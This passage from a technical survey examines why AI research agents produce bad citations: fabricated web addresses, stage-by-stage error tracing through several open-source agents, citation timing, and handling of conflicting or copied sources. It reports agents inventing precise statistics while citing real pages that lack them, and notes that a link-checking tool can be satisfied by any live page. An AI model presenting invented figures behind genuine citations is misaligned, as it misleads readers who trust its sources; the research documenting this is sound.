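The gap between the last two columns shows that about two thirds of the dead addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent were once real pages, which suggests that the agent found them through an out-of-date search index. None of the dead addresses from GPT-4.1 had an archived copy, so the model probably made them up. But the 5.4% is only 18 of 336 addresses.

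Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep research agents fabricate a larger share of their web addresses (10.7%) than ordinary models with search (4.8%). But this result mainly reflects Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight ordinary models. The researchers suspect that OpenAI lets its agent cite only pages it has visited, but they had no way to check. They left out three other systems, including a version of Nvidia's AI-Q, because every address from these systems was classed as fabricated, which suggested to them that no real search had happened.

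The archive test counts a real page as fabricated if the Wayback Machine never saved it, and an invented address as valid if the website redirects that address to its home page. The systems also date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

In a second test, 8.2% of 168,021 addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 didn't load. The researchers took these addresses from the part of the response where each interface stores its search results. The models presumably didn't write them, so most of those that didn't load are more likely to be old search results than inventions.

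To help models correct bad citations, Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line tool that requests an address and returns one of four verdicts: live, dead with an archived copy, probably fabricated, or unknown. A model can call the tool on its own citations, replace the bad ones and check again. On 435 questions, the share of addresses that didn't load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 addresses per question in this experiment, compared with 46 in the earlier test, so citing fewer pages may account for some of its improvement.

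The status of between 10% and 20% of the addresses stayed unknown, mostly because websites block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 such pages from the earlier test in a real browser, 89% were live or behind a paywall or similar barrier. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final addresses still didn't load.

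The tool checks only whether a page loads. A model that has to replace a dead address can pass the check with any live page on the subject. The study didn't measure whether the replacements supported the claims.

A registry makes most of this repair unnecessary. The model writes P102 and the program looks up the address, so an address that the system never fetched can't appear in the answer. Rao and colleagues make the same point about systems that search a fixed collection, and they propose restricting models to visited pages as a next step. The registry should only accept pages that the system has opened, since a search result can be a dead link. A page can still disappear after the system has read it, but the program will at least have the stored text.

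The model still chooses the identifier, however. If it writes P101 instead of P102, the reader gets a working link to the wrong page. A program can catch some of these errors by searching the cited page's stored text for the figures and names in the claim. "The council ordered 2,150 people to leave (P101)" fails because 2,150 isn't in the newspaper article, P101. But "about 1,200 people had left (P103)" passes even if the model took the figure from the newspaper, because the blog, P103, has the same figure. "2,150 people left (P102)" also passes, because the model cited the right page but misread it.

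### Citing while writing or afterwards

In the registry procedure, the writer places each identifier while writing the claim. Anthropic's citation agent instead adds citations after the report is finished. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets. Nearly all the methods it tested used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

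Citations were scored against a list of correct sources for each question. The "correctness" score combines the share of the model's citations that are on the list with the share of the list that the model cited. "Coverage" is the share of the listed sources that appear in the response. Coverage should therefore be almost the same as the second part of correctness, but the reported numbers are often far apart, so small differences in either score probably don't mean much.

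The fairest comparison is between two versions of a standard setup that retrieves passages first, because they differ mainly in when they add citations.

| Dataset | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
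| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Adding citations after writing improved coverage on every dataset, though barely on the scientific papers, and lowered correctness on three of the four. This makes sense because a second pass can look for a source for every sentence, but will sometimes pick a poor match. The gap was wider with more elaborate methods. On FEVER, one that cites while writing scored 0.94 for correctness but only 0.27 for coverage, while one that adds citations afterwards scored 0.77 for correctness and 0.74 for coverage. However, those two methods differ in much more than timing.

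Two university library staff also checked 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset. The cited sources supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations added during writing. At least one citation was fabricated or outside the reference collection in 37% of answers with citations added afterwards and 41% of those with citations added during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards when the stakes are high, and citing while writing when individual claims need strict checking.

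The data only weakly support that recommendation. On ALCE, adding citations afterwards scored 0.88 for correctness without a retrieval step and 0.34 with one. The paper doesn't explain this result, which contradicts its conclusion that retrieval helps throughout. The choice of model also matters, because citing while writing depends on the model following the format in the prompt (*C²-Cite*, 2026), and a current large model should be much better at this than an 8-billion-parameter one.

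Methods for adding citations after the text is written also vary widely in accuracy. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) has a model write a short program that would rebuild the finished text from source sentences, then cites the sentences the program uses. This method scored 47.4 out of 100 for matching individual sentences to the right sources, compared with 7.8 for simply asking a model for the sources. However, a program that could have produced a sentence is only weak evidence of how the sentence was actually produced.

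None of the scores in the comparison by Saxena and colleagues measures whether the writer relied on the cited source, and a citation added afterwards can't show that it did. To keep the writer's own citations and still fill the gaps, a developer can have the writer place identifiers as it writes, then run a second pass that looks only in the registry for sources to cite in the sentences that have no identifiers. The record should mark which citations came from the second pass.

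### How Google chooses links for AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the generated summaries at the top of many Google search results. In November 2026, Google explained their links in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026) quotes it at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. The system starts with the ranked results for the user's query and gives the model snippets from those pages. The model may then run related searches for different parts of the question. In Google's example, a user has a lawn full of weeds, and the system might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

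The model writes the response from these results, then cites and links to pages that support the information, a step Google calls corroboration. In this description, a link means that the page agrees with the response, but the model may not have relied on it. However, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reports an analysis in which the cited sources did not support one in nine claims.

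After the model has found its supporting pages, Google's systems choose which links to show. They weigh relevance and quality against a clear layout on phones and computers and a diverse set of sources. A page that supports a sentence, or even the page the sentence came from, can therefore lose its link for lack of room. A registry would keep that page's identifier next to the claim regardless of screen space.

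## Writing the answer from notes: where claims and citations go wrong

A registry can ensure that P102 always leads to the council's report, but not that the report supports the sentence a model writes before P102. If the sentence doesn't match the page, the error could have arisen at any stage from the page reader to the writer. Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors through AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the top three open-source systems on the leaderboard of DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks written by experts.

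The three systems divide the work in similar ways but use different models. AI-Q uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to plan and write, and a much smaller open model, Nemotron Nano 30B, to do the research. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano to read pages, the larger GPT-5 mini to take notes and draft the report, and the full GPT-5 to edit the draft. TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for everything.

### Testing each stage against its own inputs

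The usual way to check a report is to compare each sentence with the pages it cites, which can show that a sentence is wrong but not how it became wrong. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each stage's output only with the material that stage received, treating that material as correct. By this standard, a writer that accurately repeats a false note has made no mistake.

The test takes one sentence at a time, with GPT-5 mini as the judge:

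1. Find every passage in the stage's inputs that supports the sentence. If all of them together don't fully support it, the sentence is a **hallucination**.
2. Work out which citations belong to each passage, and set aside the passages that have none. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
3. Work out which citations belong to the sentence itself, including any nearby in the text that cover it. If it has none, the error is **uncited output**.
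4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these passages don't support it, the sentence has **insufficient citations**. Otherwise it is correct.

The test ends at the first failure, so a sentence that is both invented and uncited counts only as a hallucination. "Hallucination" here means only that the stage's inputs don't support the sentence, which may still be true. Snippets get only the simpler test described earlier, which checks whether the page supports them.

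Suppose the writer of the flood report receives three notes. One reads "The council ordered 2,150 people to leave, and 1,640 did (P102)". Another reads "About 1,200 people had left by the first nightfall (P101)". The last, "Most of those who left stayed with relatives", has no citation. The writer could then make any of the four errors:

| Sentence in the report | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "1,640 people left, most of them by bus (P102)." | Hallucination | No note mentions buses |
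| "Most of those who left stayed with relatives (P102)." | Uncited input reliance | The note about relatives has no citation, so the writer had no grounds for adding P102 |
| "The council ordered 2,150 people to leave." | Uncited output | The note cites P102, but the writer left it out |
| "About 1,200 people had left by the first nightfall, and 1,640 left in all (P102)." | Insufficient citations | The figure of 1,200 needs P101 as well |

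The real errors are similar. AI-Q's writer paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the note's link to the letter. In another case, a researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, or about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The press release gives the $1 billion figure but not the percentage, which came from other pages that the researcher didn't cite.

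Hirsch and colleagues trace an error by starting with a sentence in the final report that its cited pages don't support. They test the writer first and stop if the writer made a mistake. Otherwise, they follow the supporting passages back to the stage that produced them and test that stage, continuing until they find a mistake or reach the original page.

Suppose the writer copied the earlier error, "2,150 people left (P102)", from a note with the same words and citation, so the writer passes. The error counts as the researcher's hallucination, because the researcher had only the snippet "2,150 people", which doesn't support "left". The page reader also passes, even though it cut the words "ordered to leave", because the snippet is on the page.

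One trace from AI-Q shows how later stages can make an invented claim harder to notice. While taking notes on Google's service for running clusters of servers, a researcher agent invented a procedure for changing a cluster's size on a schedule. The procedure included commands that aren't in Google's documentation, but the agent cited the real documentation page for it. The writer agent condensed this into a general recommendation to schedule limits on cluster size and kept the citation. A user who tried the invented commands would have found the mistake at once, but the report no longer contained them.

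### Error rates at each stage

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions and, for each question, sampled up to ten sentences from each stage. The table shows the share of sampled sentences or snippets that had at least one of the errors.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summary of one page | none produced | 0.9% | 14.9% |
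| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | none produced | none produced |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| First draft of the report | no separate stage | 61.6% | no separate stage |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Most stages that combine pages make far more mistakes than stages that work from a single page. The 62.0% figure is for the answer that AI-Q's commercial search service generates from its top three results. MS-Agent's 0.9% may look slightly better than it should because the system passes on very short pages unabridged, but that can't explain much of the difference.

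Hallucinations make up 79% of the errors in the notes in AI-Q and 92% in MS-Agent. A researcher has to decide which statements on different pages are about the same thing, and can easily attach a figure from one page to a subject from another, producing a claim that no page supports even if each half is correct.

A claim can also be right but cite the wrong page. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined six research systems on 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause errors. When a cited page didn't support a claim, they searched everything else the system had retrieved. They found support there for about a third of the unsupported claims from OpenAI's agent and two thirds of those from Salesforce's open-source agent, with the other four systems in between. Better records of which page each claim came from could have prevented many of these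 citation errors.

AI agents make similar mistakes when they write papers about experiments they have run. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had people check 256 numbers in 18 such papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for the number missed between 87% and 95% of these mistakes.

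### Why most errors in the final report come from the writer

The researcher is AI-Q's least reliable stage, but only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports began there, while the writer introduced 84.7%. In MS-Agent, the model that edits the report introduced 52.6% of the errors and the model that drafts it introduced 47.4%. In TrajectoryKit, the writer introduced all the errors.

AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7%, meaning that the cited pages fully supported that share of the claims needing a citation. About 41 in every 100 such claims therefore failed. The writer makes a mistake in about 31 of every 100 sentences, and by definition all of these mistakes are in the final report, so they could account for about three quarters of the failures.

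The researcher's mistakes, by contrast, often don't reach the report. The writer uses only part of the notes, and AI-Q attaches the raw snippets to them, so a sentence can be based on a sound snippet even if the note above it is wrong. The trace also runs backward from the report. If the writer takes a false statement from a note and also drops its citation, the trace stops at the writer and never reaches the false note. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors where the writer was the last stage to make a mistake, and a perfect writer wouldn't remove all of them.

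Low citation recall also doesn't necessarily mean that a system invents a lot. The last column below is calculated from the published recall and the share of final-report errors that were hallucinations.

| System | Citation recall | Unsupported sentences per 100 | Of these, hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 41 | about 13 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 72 | about 8 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 93 | about 88 |

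MS-Agent has half of AI-Q's recall but apparently fewer inventions. Its recall is low partly because the final report sometimes cites the system's internal notes, with markers such as "Note: 02e74b", which Hirsch and colleagues don't count as citations. Each note lists the addresses of its sources, so an ordinary program could replace the markers with real links. However, the figure of 8 for MS-Agent's inventions is a minimum, because some of the notes and drafts behind those markers will also be wrong.

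TrajectoryKit's problem is much more serious. Its writer repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited real pages that don't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a measure of overall quality, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

AI-Q's built-in citation check couldn't have caught most of these errors, because it doesn't compare claims with the pages they cite. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Deep Researcher Agent*, the check compares every cited address with a list of retrieved sources and removes citations that don't match. It also accepts some addresses that the system never retrieved, if they are subpages of one that it did. When the check removes a citation, the claim can stay in the report without one. The system has since changed, and the error rates above may not apply to the version described in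 NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, which has a separate writer and a citation check that developers can switch off.

The labels are only moderately reliable. For 50 sentences from AI-Q, pairs of graduate students chose a label independently, and a third student settled any disagreement. The automatic test chose the same label in 76% of cases. Kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.62 between the test and the students' labels, compared with 0.71 between the students. The difference between 3.8% and 70.8% is far too large to come from labeling mistakes, but a difference of a few points between two kinds of error could. Tracing back through two stages also requires two correct verdicts.

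Locating errors automatically is generally difficult. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gave four models complete records of research runs and had them mark the faulty passages. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from about 22 to 55 with a method that checks the record claim by claim. The 100-point scale penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

### How small losses multiply

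A system with several fairly reliable stages can still produce an unreliable report. Suppose the page reader gets 96% of its statements right, the researcher keeps 90% of those right, and the writer keeps 80% of what is left. If no stage repairs an earlier mistake, the share of correct statements in the report is

0.96 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.69

Nearly a third of the statements are wrong, although no single stage loses more than a fifth. Of the three changes considered here, improving the writer would help most. A writer that kept 90% would raise the share of correct statements to 0.78. Leaving out the researcher would raise it to 0.77, provided the writer did equally well without the notes, and a perfect page reader would raise it only to 0.72.

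In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested whether later stages repair mistakes. Each message contained twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. A model had to pass on the whole message, and the next model saw only that version, for six handovers in all. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third handover. The false name was still there after the sixth in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the message's format. Nothing in the messages could have revealed the mistake. A writer with only a false note is in the same position and would have to go back to the page to repair the mistake.

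The simple product underestimates AI-Q's citation recall, though. Multiplying the measured rates for snippets, notes and the final report gives 0.96 × 0.29 × 0.69 = 0.19, but the actual recall was 0.59. Multiplying the rates is appropriate if every sentence passes through every stage and the writer picks notes at random, but AI-Q's writer can use the attached snippets and ignore a bad note. The formula is most useful for a system where the writer sees only the notes.

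### Stronger models or easier tasks

Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model affects which kind of error dominates more than the architecture does. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the strongest model writes or edits the final report, and most of its mistakes concern citations. Most mistakes by the weaker models at earlier stages are hallucinations. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and hallucinations dominate at every stage. They call this evidence observational because nobody ran the same system with the models swapped.

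How often errors occur seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the model. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano made mistakes in 0.9% of its single-page summaries, while the larger GPT-5 mini made them in 46.6% of its notes from several pages. TrajectoryKit uses the same model throughout, and its error rate rises from 14.9% for single-page summaries to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for reports. Some of these tests are harder to pass because they also check citations, but most of the errors in the notes and reports were hallucinations.

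Zeng's experiment is better controlled, since every model had to pass on the same messages. After six handovers, a strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every format, while a small one kept between 61% and 82%. The gap is large, though the two models differ in much more than size. Zeng also cites an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that those stages had to transform the information, not just pass it on. Researchers and writers also transform information when they select, combine and shorten it, so a strong model's near-perfect copying is weak evidence of how well it would write notes.

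*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), a test of research reports that draw on text and images, provides further evidence that model strength matters. Stronger models stood out more on citations and supported claims than on the general quality of the report. Zhan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about model strength after replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent, on 20 questions. The share of propagated errors that occurred late in a run barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.7%. But that share doesn't measure how many errors there were, so GPT-5 could have made far fewer.

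A developer can act on this question before it is settled. Combining pages is the hardest task in these systems, and AI-Q uses its weakest model for it. Two obvious experiments are to use a stronger model as the researcher and to change the system so that it doesn't need a stronger one.

The wording of the instructions can also help, at least with copying. In Zeng's test, the strong model lost no facts over six handovers when the prompt told it to include every fact and keep numbers and names exactly as they were. The small model did best with the same instruction, but still lost 18% of the facts. When it used a fixed form with a field for each type of fact, it lost 20% of the facts when first filling in the form, then fewer than 5 percentage points over the next five handovers.

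### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes. In the first, the program discarded the researcher's notes and gave the writer only the raw snippets from the pages the notes cited. AI-Q was already attaching these snippets, so the change needed no new searches. In the second, they kept the notes and added an instruction to the writer's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." They put it right after an existing instruction to fall back on the best available analysis when searches find too little. That existing instruction may well have been encouraging uncited claims.

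They tested each change separately on 50 questions. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claim. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| No uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

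The original system's recall is higher here than the 58.7% reported earlier because that figure came from only 20 of the questions.

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points, but we can't tell from the averages alone whether the gain is real. Treating the original and snippet versions as independent samples gives a standard error of √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points, for the difference between them, which is larger than the gain. But all three versions answered the same questions, so a paired test, which looks at the change on each question, could give a much clearer result. The 6.5-point rise in precision with snippets is somewhat better supported.

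A second trace is further evidence that the instruction had some effect. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the writer's errors. But citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two kinds of citation error must have grown from about 22% to 47% of the writer's errors. The writer seems to have started citing sentences it would previously have left uncited, but often without all the pages they needed. The researcher's share of the errors in the final report rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as one would expect when the writer makes fewer errors.

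The snippet version is probably the better starting point for a new system, because it removes the least reliable stage between reading a page and writing about it, with little or no loss of quality. It depends on snippets that keep their context. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built on a similar principle. When its page reader finds something useful, the program stores the exact quotation with the page's address, a short summary and the question it helps to answer. No model rewrites these records before the writing stage. The researcher's conclusions can still guide the outline, but the wording and the citation come from the page.

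Revising a report can remove supported claims and citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's deep research agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations when it revised a finished report. After Perplexity's Sonar agent reviewed and rewrote its own reports, 68% of them had no citations. In *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, Chen and Bao (2026) extended MS-Agent so that it updates a report section by section. The program stores the address and full text of every source with the report, and the model can leave a section alone if nothing has changed. The updated reports were about as good as newly written ones and kept far more of the earlier text, but they didn't measure whether the cited pages still supported the claims.

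## Recognising when sources disagree, and why

A report can match its notes and include every citation, yet still mislead because the notes contain different answers. In the flood example, a search for how many people left finds 1,200, 1,640 and 2,150. All three can be right, because they differ in date or in what they count. Calling this a dispute would mislead the reader about as badly as picking a figure at random.

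### The categories of the CONFLICTS benchmark

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 search queries sorted into five categories by how their search results differ. Each category calls for a different kind of answer.

| Category | Queries | Example | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? One page has 10 April 1912, another just April 1912 | The plain fact |
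| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city | All the answers, combined |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | A neutral account of each view |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages of different ages have 35, 37 and 38 | The latest figure |
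| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page has the date of the last episode | The correct date, without the wrong one |

The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. Complementary answers can therefore differ for several reasons. The question may be ambiguous, since "CI" in a police report can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector. The pages may use different definitions, for example if one names the largest airport by area and another the busiest by passengers. Or they may describe different places or groups of people.

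Outdated information can be harder to distinguish from misinformation. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, a 2026 paper with similar categories, has a useful rule. A disagreement counts as a conflict over time only if every piece of evidence was true at its own date, whereas in misinformation some of the evidence is false.

The category of a disagreement depends on the question as well as the pages. In the flood example, pages A and B differ by date. If the user asks how many people left, page A is outdated because the number changed between the first night and the end of the flood, so the answer should be 1,640. But if the user asks how quickly the town emptied, the pages are complementary and both figures belong in the answer.

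"Ordered to leave" and "left" mean different things. Cattan and colleagues don't treat a page as conflicting if it is on the subject but doesn't answer the query. One of the Titanic results mentions 11 April, when the ship anchored at Queenstown in Ireland, but they still classify the query as "no conflict". The council's figure of 2,150 is also a correct answer to a different but related question. Page C agrees with page A only because its author copied page A, so it adds no evidence.

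### How well models name the category

The queries in CONFLICTS come from five existing question sets, and each query has about nine Google results. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled every query separately and then settled their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. To save reading time, the annotators could also consult the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro had drawn from each page. The researchers chose question sets likely to produce disagreement, so the counts in the table don't show how common each kind is on the web. They suspect that misinformation is rare because search engines push unreliable pages out of the top ten.

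The five models in the original experiment named the right category for between 53.1% and 65.3% of queries. Always answering "no conflict" would score 35%. In October 2026, *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* by Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on 406 of the queries. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, and letting it reason for longer lowered the score to 66.7%. Eleven decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, so the strongest current models may well do better.

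Only four of the test queries involved misinformation, too few to measure how well models recognise it, so Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries without a conflict and rewrote one search result in each to contain a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 52.1% of these as misinformation and labelled more than a quarter "no conflict". A page reader or researcher that doesn't recognise the planted page as false can repeat its claim with an accurate citation. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research agents, found that one plausible false page could lead them to a wrong conclusion even after they had retrieved the decisive evidence against it.

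Replacing the five-way choice with a series of simpler yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy for all 11 decision models. Khatri and colleagues looked into the cause with one of them. When asked whether all the answers could be correct, it answered yes for contested topics almost as often as for complementary information, and it labelled 89 of 102 contested queries "complementary". A writer that relied on this label would blend opposing views into one answer. The label matters because models use the suitable form of answer much more often when they are given the correct category.

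People find the categories easier to apply. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, used these five categories for a benchmark of 736 examples, and their reviewers chose the same category 95% of the time. In a separate review of their training data, agreement was 83%, so some cases are borderline even for people.

### Detecting a disagreement

A system can't name the cause of a disagreement until it has noticed one. Comparing whole pages is hopeless, because two pages about the same flood differ in nearly every sentence. It has to compare individual claims:

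1. **Extract the claims.** From each page, take the claims that bear on the question. Record the quantity, what it counts, the date it applies to, and the place or group it covers. Keep the snippet with the record.
2. **Align them.** Find the claims that are about the same thing. Ten pages with 20 claims each contain 200 claims, or 19,900 possible pairs, and almost none of those pairs are worth comparing.
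3. **Test each pair.** Ask whether both claims could be true at once, given their dates and scope.
4. **Look for the cause.** If they can't both be true, or a field is missing, go back to the pages before reporting a contradiction.

The flood pages produce these records:

| Page | Quantity | What it counts | Date it applies to | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, newspaper | about 1,200 | people who had left | first nightfall | anyone in the town |
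| B, council | 2,150 | people who received an order | whole flood | people under an order |
| B, council | 1,640 | people who left | whole flood | people under an order |
| C, blog | about 1,200 | people who had left | not given | not given |

The 2,150 can't be compared with the other figures because no other record counts orders. The newspaper's 1,200 and the council's 1,640 can be compared, and they are compatible because more people could have left after the first night. The last column also shows that the council counted only people under an order, while the reporter may have counted anybody who drove away. A newspaper figure of 1,900 could therefore also be compatible with the council's, since some people might have left without an order.

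*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure of this kind that starts from a finished answer. A model splits the answer into claims, then judges whether each page supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. The program reports a conflict if at least one page supports a claim and at least one contradicts it. With Gemini 3.5 Flash judging the pages, the verdict was correct on 93.5% of 2,293 examples. The procedure found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real.

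More than half of the examples come from collections in which researchers had altered pages to create contradictions, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. For ambiguous questions, the procedure found only 84% of the conflicts. One such question is about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, for which the pages give figures from different years.

Liu and colleagues also examined 50 of the mistakes by hand. In 28, the benchmark's label was wrong, sometimes because the answer had since changed. In 11, the page contradicted itself. One page on whether cats understand human emotions cites experts on both sides, then concludes that cats can't read minds. The model labelled it as contradicting the claim, but the human label was "support". Five more mistakes came from confusing people or things with similar names, a failure of alignment.

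Checking a finished answer can't reveal a disagreement about something the writer left out. Mishra and colleagues have their models compare the pages before answering. The models write a verdict and a one-sentence key fact for each page, then name the kind of conflict. The writer can then use the disagreement in the answer, provided the key facts still contain the words that explain it.

### When the summary drops the explanation

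Those words are often lost before anyone compares the pages. Cattan and colleagues found this with the query "When did Toyota first come?" Google's short previews gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years, which seemed to conflict. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. The researchers therefore gave annotators and models a longer, 512-token passage from each page.

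A page reader that summarises each page separately can create the same problem by dropping "by nightfall" from page A's figure, since nothing on page A shows that those words explain the difference from page B's number. A stronger model at the comparison stage can't recover the explanation from the summaries alone.

Dropping qualifiers can also hide a real difference between sources. If one page reported that 1,640 people were under orders to leave and another that 1,640 people left, careless summaries would seem to confirm each other.

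Keeping the publication date helps, but probably less than one would expect. When Khatri and colleagues removed the dates from all the search results, no model's accuracy changed significantly. They think the models recognise old pages from their wording, such as "former" or "as of". A summary that leaves out those words would remove that clue. Publication dates can also mislead. If the blogger copied the newspaper's figure two months after the flood, page C would be the newest of the three pages but have the oldest number. The date a figure applies to therefore needs its own field, separate from the publication date.

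The simplest remedy is to reread the claims in context. The program stored each snippet's position, so when two claims seem to clash, it can fetch the paragraphs around them and give both passages to a model together. Few pairs need this check, so it takes little compute compared with rereading every page in full.

### Why counting pages overstates agreement

If pages A and C both have 1,200 and only page B has 1,640, a simple vote picks the wrong answer. Two sources are independent only if neither takes the fact from the other or from a common origin, and page C fails this test. Page A might fail it too, because the reporter may have got the figure by phoning the council, which would give pages A and B a common origin even though they share no wording. A page can also be independent on one claim but not another, since the blogger could have copied the figure and still added a first-hand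 account of the traffic.

Copies are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because they had only about 28% of the collection and many matching articles were in the missing part. Of 150 matching pairs they sorted by cause, 52 came from news agencies, 40 from sharing between papers with the same owner, 22 from syndicated material, eight from press releases and one from a republished article. The other 27 were false matches on shared text such as login pages.

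*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* includes a formula that shows how little such repetition is worth. Suppose k pages each estimate the same quantity with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two pages have correlation ρ. The average of the k estimates has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, while the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

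where n is the number of independent pages that would be equally informative. Ten pages with ρ = 0 are worth ten. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and no number of further pages would bring the total above two. Word-for-word copies have ρ = 1, so ten of them are worth one. Nobody knows ρ for a set of search results, so a system can't calculate n, but the formula explains why a tenth similar article should barely change its confidence.

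Counting each origin only once can understate the evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models simulated reports about a yes-or-no fact, with three reports from each of two origins. Each report was right 65% of the time. When an origin's three reports agreed and their errors were independent, they were worth three reports. At an error correlation of 0.3 they were worth 1.7, and only exact copies were worth one. In the independent case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each origin once, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability. Similarly, two reporters who each count the people at the same shelter share an origin, but each can catch the other's miscount.

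Models also tend to treat copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues made up claims about people who don't exist, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports they were given. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three identical reports from different outlets. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Telling these two models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims with three copies, but none when it was told they were reprints.

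Removing the copies before a model sees them is safer. When Metales and colleagues showed phi4 one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the copied false claims instead of about 60%. Their program finds copies by comparing runs of five words, and it caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Another test, which checks whether a later article contains new names, caught most reworded copies but only 17% of naturally occurring articles with a shared source.

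A model may recognise that two sources share an origin and still treat them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested models on medical papers, where one clinical trial often leads to several publications. In one example, about the migraine drug erenumab, GPT-5.5 saw a paper on a trial called STRIVE, then had to choose which of two further papers came from a different trial. It was right in all ten attempts. In five separate runs, it had to combine the original paper with the later STRIVE paper, and each time it marked the later one as independent corroboration. The same thing happened with two other drug topics.

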